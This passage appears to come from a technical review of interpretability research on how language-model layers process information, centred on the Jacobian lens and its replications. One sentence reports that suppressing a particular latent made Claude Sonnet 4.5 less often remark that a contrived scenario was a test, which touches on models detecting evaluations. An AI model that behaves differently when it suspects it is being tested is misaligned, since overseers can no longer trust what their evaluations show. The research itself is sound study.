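Larger models seem to do similar work in the same order, spread over more layers. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-14B from those of the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. The best matches were generally between layers at the same relative depth, which supports comparing models by relative depth.

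Researchers disagree about whether harder problems use more layers. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Csordás and colleagues found that they do. But both averaged over answers several tokens long, and many of those tokens may be easy even when the problem is hard. Curth and colleagues used one-token answers and found a difference in some of the larger models, where answers about shorter stories became readable several layers earlier than answers about longer ones.

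Long tasks may change the layers' relative influence more than hard questions do. In *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, Cui and Luo (2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, including Qwen3-30B-Thinking, on multi-turn research, coding and table-processing tasks with tools. In one experiment, they skipped a layer for the earlier part of a conversation and measured the change in later predictions. On the first turn, the middle and deep layers had little influence, as Csordás and colleagues would expect. By the fourth turn of a coding task, layers from about 10 to 45 had much more influence.

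If this holds up, late layers in long tasks refine the current prediction and also write information that later positions use. But each turn adds text, so skipping a layer changes the model's vectors at more positions, which could increase the effect even if the layers worked as before. Comparing these tasks with equally long texts that need no planning would help separate the two explanations.

### From layers to units

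None of these experiments shows directly whether a layer's units are input-tuned or output-tuned. The first layer, for example, matters greatly for the output, though most of its units are input-tuned. And deleting a layer full of prediction neurons may do little damage if neighbouring layers contain others for the same tokens.

A layer's total output can even show the opposite trend from its neurons. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly oppose the residual stream and those in the second half reinforce it. Gerstner and Schütze found in smaller Llama models that neurons in the early-middle layers mostly reinforce what they read and those at the end oppose it. These findings are compatible because Csordás and colleagues compared a layer's output with everything in the stream, while Gerstner and Schütze compared a neuron's output with the one direction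 it reads.

Mixture-of-experts models allow a partial test, because researchers can change which neurons are used without removing the whole layer. *UniPool* (2026) reports that assigning tokens to experts at random in a layer in the deeper half of a model lowered average benchmark accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points in three models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B. Much of what such a layer contributes therefore doesn't depend on a precise choice of experts. This could mean that several experts contain similar output-tuned neurons, or that the benchmarks rarely depend on what that layer provides.

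The stages are also averages over many tokens. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, one layer may take part in several stages, and individual tokens may follow different paths. *BUDDY* (2026) ranks the layers of Llama 2 7B by how much the model's predictions worsen without them. Depending on the input, layer 10 ranked anywhere from 0 (the most dispensable) to 26 (among the least). An output-tuned unit for a common function word could be useful at a depth where, for most nouns, the model is still interpreting the text.

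Removing only a layer's output-tuned units, and separately only its input-tuned units, would test more directly whether the four stages reflect the kinds of unit at each depth. If they do, removing output-tuned units should mainly affect the current prediction, and removing input-tuned units should mainly affect what later layers compute.

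## Averaged downstream effects and the middle layers

Most of the evidence about how units affect the output relies on the logit lens, which works only if a direction means the same thing at an earlier layer as at the end of the model. The logit lens misses effects that depend on later layers converting one direction into another, as presumably happens when the "primary" latent leads to "school". It may therefore understate how much early and middle units affect the output.

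The tuned lens, which learns a matrix and an offset for each layer, was an earlier attempt at a correction. It is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it favours anything that helps guess that prediction, even if the model has not yet worked it out. In the early layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens comes from the offset, which is the same for every input. This strengthens the suspicion that the common words in early tuned-lens readings come from the lens rather than the model.

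### The average effect of a small change

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and other researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Here it describes how much each entry of the final residual-stream vector at position $t'$ would change after a small change to the vector at layer $l$ and position $t$. The researchers average this matrix over all positions $t$, over the same and all later positions $t'$, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens:

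$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x^{L}_{t'}}{\partial x^{l}_{t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}_l(x) = \text{softmax}\!\left(W_U^{\top}\,\text{LN}(J_l\,x)\right)$$

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Each token has a direction at each layer, $J_l^{\top}u$, where $u$ is the token's unembedding vector. Moving the residual stream along this direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later.

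The three-dimensional example from the section on architecture shows the difference. An early unit writes $(0.1, 0, 1)$, and a later neuron reads the third dimension and writes twice as much to the "school" dimension. Suppose that this neuron is active in half of all contexts. The average slope from the third dimension to the second is then 1, and

$$J\,v = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

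The logit lens gives "primary" 0.1 and "school" 0, while the Jacobian lens gives "school" 1.

In one example, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model's output only counts, but in the middle layers the Jacobian lens shows words such as "thoughts" and "AI", along with "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. The lens switches to the predicted next token only in the last few layers.

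Another prompt, whose answer is "red", allows a direct comparison of the three lenses. To answer it, the model has to work out that the question is about Mars. The paper numbers layers by relative depth, from 0 to 100.

| Lens | Top readings, from lower to higher layers |
|---|---|
| Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Logit | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
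| Tuned | "red" from layer 38 onwards |

The researchers also assembled six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step that the model does not write down. The Jacobian lens found these steps more often than the logit lens on all six sets, though the margin was modest on two, and the tuned lens did worst. On two-step factual questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate step changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the two older lenses as largely useless for interventions, which seems too strong, since removing their directions had about half the effect.

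### Three bands of layers

The researchers divide Sonnet 4.5 into three bands, with boundaries at about layers 38 and 92. They first compared how the token directions are arranged at each pair of layers. The layers fell into three groups with similar arrangements: about the first third, most of the rest, and the last few. Four statistics of the lens change at similar depths:

| Statistic | First third | Middle band | Last few layers |
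|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens shows the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis of the token scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How long the top token persists across positions | Near chance | Longest | Back towards chance |
| Share of dimensions that the token directions span | Small | Large | Rises again |

Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, so it is zero for a normal distribution. A value near zero means no small group of tokens stands out, which fits the first third of the layers, where readings are mostly noise. In the middle band, the lens tends to show a few concepts that persist from one token to the next. The researchers call the last band "motor" because its readings relate to the token the model is about to produce.

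These middle concepts affect the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the stream with an equal amount of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps gave the predicted answer for 70% of 50 two-step questions. They also worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answer itself, by about 17 percentage points of depth, so the "spider" direction doesn't seem to work merely by containing some "8".

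In arithmetic, intermediate results appear in order across the layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 is given "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the lens ranks 21 first around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers checked this without the lens by adding the difference between the average activations for two values of an intermediate result. Changing the 21 this way altered the answer around layer 71, changing the 42 around layer 79, and changing the 49 only in the last few layers.

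The boundaries could still be artefacts of the lens, because all four statistics depend on it. The first third might contain nothing the model could put into words, or it might contain such information in a form the lens can't read. To look for the lower boundary another way, the researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". They then measured how far the resulting vector at each layer lay along the line between the vectors for the two pure names.

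In the early layers, the position on this line followed the mixture smoothly. From around layer 38, it was usually close to one end or the other, as if the model had settled on one country. This supports a real change near the lower boundary, though in a more detailed measurement the switch sharpened gradually from about layer 21 to layer 42. The result doesn't show that earlier layers lack content the model could express in words.

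### Directions that later layers amplify

If the middle band holds concepts for later use, later components should respond strongly to them. The researchers tested this by feeding single directions of length 1 into the next layer's MLP and measuring the length of the output. They divided this by the typical result for random directions:

$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \text{MLP}^{l+1}(v)\rVert}{\text{median}_r\,\lVert \text{MLP}^{l+1}(r)\rVert}$$

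The gain for the Jacobian lens's token directions is near 1 before the middle band, rises to about 10 within it, and falls again in the final layers. The gain for the output vectors of individual neurons stays near 1 throughout. The response in normal use may differ because a real residual stream contains many directions at once and the MLP is nonlinear.

The researchers then did the same for autoencoder latents. They applied the Jacobian lens to each latent's decoder vector and measured the kurtosis of the token scores, much as others had done with the logit lens to find prediction neurons. The 1% of latents with the highest kurtosis had the highest gain, while the lower half had gain close to that of random directions. Early in the middle band, the top 1% had even higher gain than the lens's own directions. Some latents may therefore be closer to the directions the model uses than any direction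 defined by a single token.

Neuron weights indicate where the model reads and writes these concepts. The researchers sorted latents into six equal samples by kurtosis and found the latent that best matched each neuron's weights. By chance, each sample would contain the best match for a sixth of the neurons. For input weights, the highest-kurtosis sample reached 42% early in the middle band, while the lowest-kurtosis sample had 6%. The pattern was similar for output weights, but the peak came late in the band. So many neurons seem to read these concepts soon after they form, while neurons that write them are most common closer to the output.

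### Latents that name a concept without predicting it

High kurtosis alone doesn't show what a latent is for, because a latent that promotes the next token also has a short list of tokens. The researchers classed a latent as "motor" if its top ten lens tokens included the actual next token in more than 10% of its strongest activations. Motor latents are much like the output-tuned latents described earlier.

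Other latents have an equally clear list of top tokens but don't predict the next token. The top tokens of one are forms of "limit" in several languages. It is active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", usually where the model isn't about to write "limit". This latent could be called input-tuned, since it is active where the text sets a numerical limit, but that label leaves out its other role of making the word "limit" available for later use. The "rabbit" planning latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku also make a word available for later use. A scale that runs from the current token to the next one can't represent this role.

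For some latents, the activating text is misleading. One latent activates most strongly on passages from hoax and April Fools' scientific papers, on subjects such as neutron capture and the Hubble constant. A labeller might read these passages and choose "technical writing", but the latent's lens tokens include "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". With the latent suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 remarked in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28, that a contrived scenario was a test.

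The lens can also describe both the encoder and the decoder of a transcoder latent. In one latent, the encoder matches words for "water" in several languages and common French words such as "avec" and "dans". Its decoder matches "eau", the French word for water, and fragments that begin with "ea". So this latent maps a concept and a language to the beginning of a word.

Two experiments support the idea that a concept can be ready for later use without affecting the next word. In the first, the researchers added the "lightning" direction to the stream while the model read a user's message asking it to report any thought implanted in its activations. The model did not write "lightning" until the point in its reply where it reported the thought.

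The second experiment used 63 sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one describing a trip with croissants and the Louvre. The model had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction at layers 75–92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it at layers 38–54 hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked for the implied country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. The model therefore uses the same concept differently at different depths, and the concept's link to the output is strongest near the end of the network.

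These latents explain only part of the low input and output scores in the middle layers. Excluding motor latents, the share with high enough kurtosis to count never exceeds about 15%. Most of the rest seem to track syntax or bookkeeping, such as the loop variable in code that counts down or the first digit of a page range. Their lens tokens are unrelated to what activates them, so an input description suits them better. The Jacobian lens also accounts for little of the residual stream. In the middle band, about 25 of its token directions are active at a time, and they never explain more than 10% of the variation.

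### Where the output begins

The last band starts much later than the first signs of output-tuned units:

| Event | Models | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction neurons start to appear | GPT-2, Pythia and others | About 50% |
| Output scores start to rise | Gemma-2 | About 66% |
| Prediction neurons are most common | GPT-2, Pythia and others | About 85% |
| Logit lens switches to the target language | Llama 2, 80 layers | About 88% |
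| Jacobian lens switches to the next token | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 92% |

The first three events concern individual units, and the last two concern the whole residual stream. A prediction neuron can raise the score of "hair" while the stream still contains mostly other concepts. The next token will rank first in the reading only after enough units have raised its score. We should therefore expect output-tuned units to appear well before the stream as a whole looks like a prediction.

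The Jacobian lens also gives less weight to the next token by design, because it includes effects on all later positions. Through most of Sonnet 4.5's layers, it predicts the next token worse than even the logit lens. The researchers call this "a feature rather than a defect", since they built the lens to find what the model is working with, not to anticipate its answer. The output score, by contrast, measures only how strongly amplifying one latent can change the next token, while reading the residual stream shows what is present in normal use.

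The lens's success at predicting the next token rises slowly throughout the middle band and jumps at roughly layer 92, so the boundary there is not a sharp beginning either. The researchers admit that they chose this boundary somewhat after the fact and have no principled definition of a motor representation.

Some of the gap may come from comparing different models. *JLence* reproduces the Jacobian lens on four small open models, including Gemma-2-9B, one of the two models with available output scores. In Gemma-2-9B, it places the middle band at layers 19–26 of 42, or 45% to 62% of depth, and output scores start to rise at layer 28. *JLence* doesn't give an exact start for the last band, but the two measures seem closer in this model than the table suggests.

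### Replications on smaller models

*JLence* finds three similar bands in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In the larger model, at layer 19 of 28, the Jacobian lens's top token matched the model's final prediction 11% of the time, compared with 3% for the logit lens. In the smaller model, the logit lens did at least as well in the middle layers, so the Jacobian lens's advantage on this measure may depend on model size.

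For a prompt that asks for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, the Jacobian lens does better than the logit lens in all four models. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the Jacobian lens ranks "Paris" between 11th and 61st in the vocabulary at layers 8–10, while the logit lens ranks it below 50,000th in the middle layers. In Gemma-2-9B, "Paris" reaches the top rank at layer 25 with the Jacobian lens and at layer 31 with the logit lens. Because "Paris" is the next token, these results show that the Jacobian lens can sometimes reveal the output long before the last band.

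The interventions replicated less well. Removing the main lens directions from Sonnet 4.5 severely impaired multi-step reasoning but barely affected simple classification. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, removing 40 directions based on the lens reduced multi-step reasoning by 36%, and removing 40 random directions reduced it by 32%. The random directions did more damage to simpler abilities. This test removed the same directions everywhere, while the original chose them separately at each position. However, a version of *JLence* that chose them separately also found no selective effect in the Qwen models. The lens may therefore read the middle layers of small models without isolating directions that are especially important for reasoning. Results from a larger open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, are more encouraging, although for some two-step questions, swapping the intermediate step and swapping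 the answer worked about equally well.

The Jacobian lens's clearest failure so far is on GPT-2. In an independent test, the logit lens ranked the model's eventual next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Sonnet 4.5 shows a similar pattern on next-token prediction, so this part of the result doesn't contradict the original paper. The Jacobian lens also did worse on tokens one to five positions further ahead, which is harder to explain.

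The logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2, and the test didn't cover unspoken intermediate steps, where the Jacobian lens should help most. The averaging method also matters. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text improved the Jacobian lens's ranking in the early layers about twentyfold, though it still did worse than the logit lens. Until someone tests GPT-2 on prompts with a known intermediate step, the result is best taken as evidence that the Jacobian lens doesn't improve on the logit lens for every model and purpose.

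### Concepts without a token of their own

The Jacobian lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. For a question whose intermediate step is photosynthesis, the best it can show is "phot". The Anthropic researchers therefore also tried a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words, whatever their length in tokens. For each word $w$, they wrote passages that stop just before it and computed

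$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average vector at the end of those passages, $\mu$ is the average over the passages for all words, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the vectors and $\lambda$ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse. The result is a direction that separates contexts where the model is about to say $w$ from the others. This lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens became much worse as words got longer. But the template lens has some of the tuned lens's weakness, and sometimes skips straight to the answer.

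### What an average leaves out

In the three-dimensional example, the slope from the early unit to "school" averaged 1, but in any single context it was either 0 or 2. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about real models, where an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that go into it.

There is a case where the average has a simple meaning. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, let $f(x)$ be the average final vector at the current and later positions, given the vector $x$ at some layer. If $x$ follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution, then

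$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right] = \text{Cov}(f(x), x)\,\text{Cov}(x)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of $f(x)$ from $x$. So for Gaussian activations, averaging causal effects and fitting a correlation give the same lens. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few entries much larger than the rest.

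Yan and colleagues allow for this by estimating two errors in Qwen3-8B, one from the non-Gaussian shape of the activations and one from the curvature of $f$, which no linear map can capture. Both errors shrink towards the final layer, which the team proposes as a reason the lens fails in early layers. If they are right, the noise in the first third of the layers reflects the lens at least as much as the model, and early units may have effects on the output that no linear average can show.

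They also found that a small minority of position pairs dominates the average. When they used only the 10% to 20% of pairs with the strongest effects, the lens showed a known intermediate concept at about 22 places (combinations of layer and position) on average, up from 18.7. When they used only each position's effect on itself, the average was still 17.1. The lens can find many intermediate concepts without using effects on later positions, which suggests that these concepts usually have some effect on the current prediction as well.

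Ostrow and colleagues show which directions the averaging favours. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

$$\lVert J_l\,v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect on the final vectors. The factors $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$ lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effects are across later positions and across contexts, respectively. If a direction pushes the output one way at one position and the opposite way at the next, the effects cancel, however large they are. The lens therefore gives more weight to slowly changing information, such as the topic of a document, than to information that changes with every word, such as its part of speech. In four open models, each tested at a layer halfway up, the lens's leading directions had effects that were both large and highly consistent.

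This weakens two pieces of evidence about the middle layers. First, lens readings there persist across positions, but the lens partly selects for persistence. That selection can't explain the whole pattern, because the lens averages the same way in the first third of the layers, where readings don't persist. But it may exaggerate the drop in persistence in the last layers, where the Jacobian approaches the identity and the lens selects less. Second, the latents that the lens doesn't capture are mostly syntactic. A syntactic latent could have strong effects on the output that change from word to word and so average out.

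Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that could find such effects by giving more weight to those that alternate at a chosen rate across positions. In a small transformer trained on artificial data, these lenses picked out the hidden states that changed at the matching rate. Applying them to the middle layers of a language model would help show how many units there have no readable effect on the output, and how many have one that the standard average cancels.
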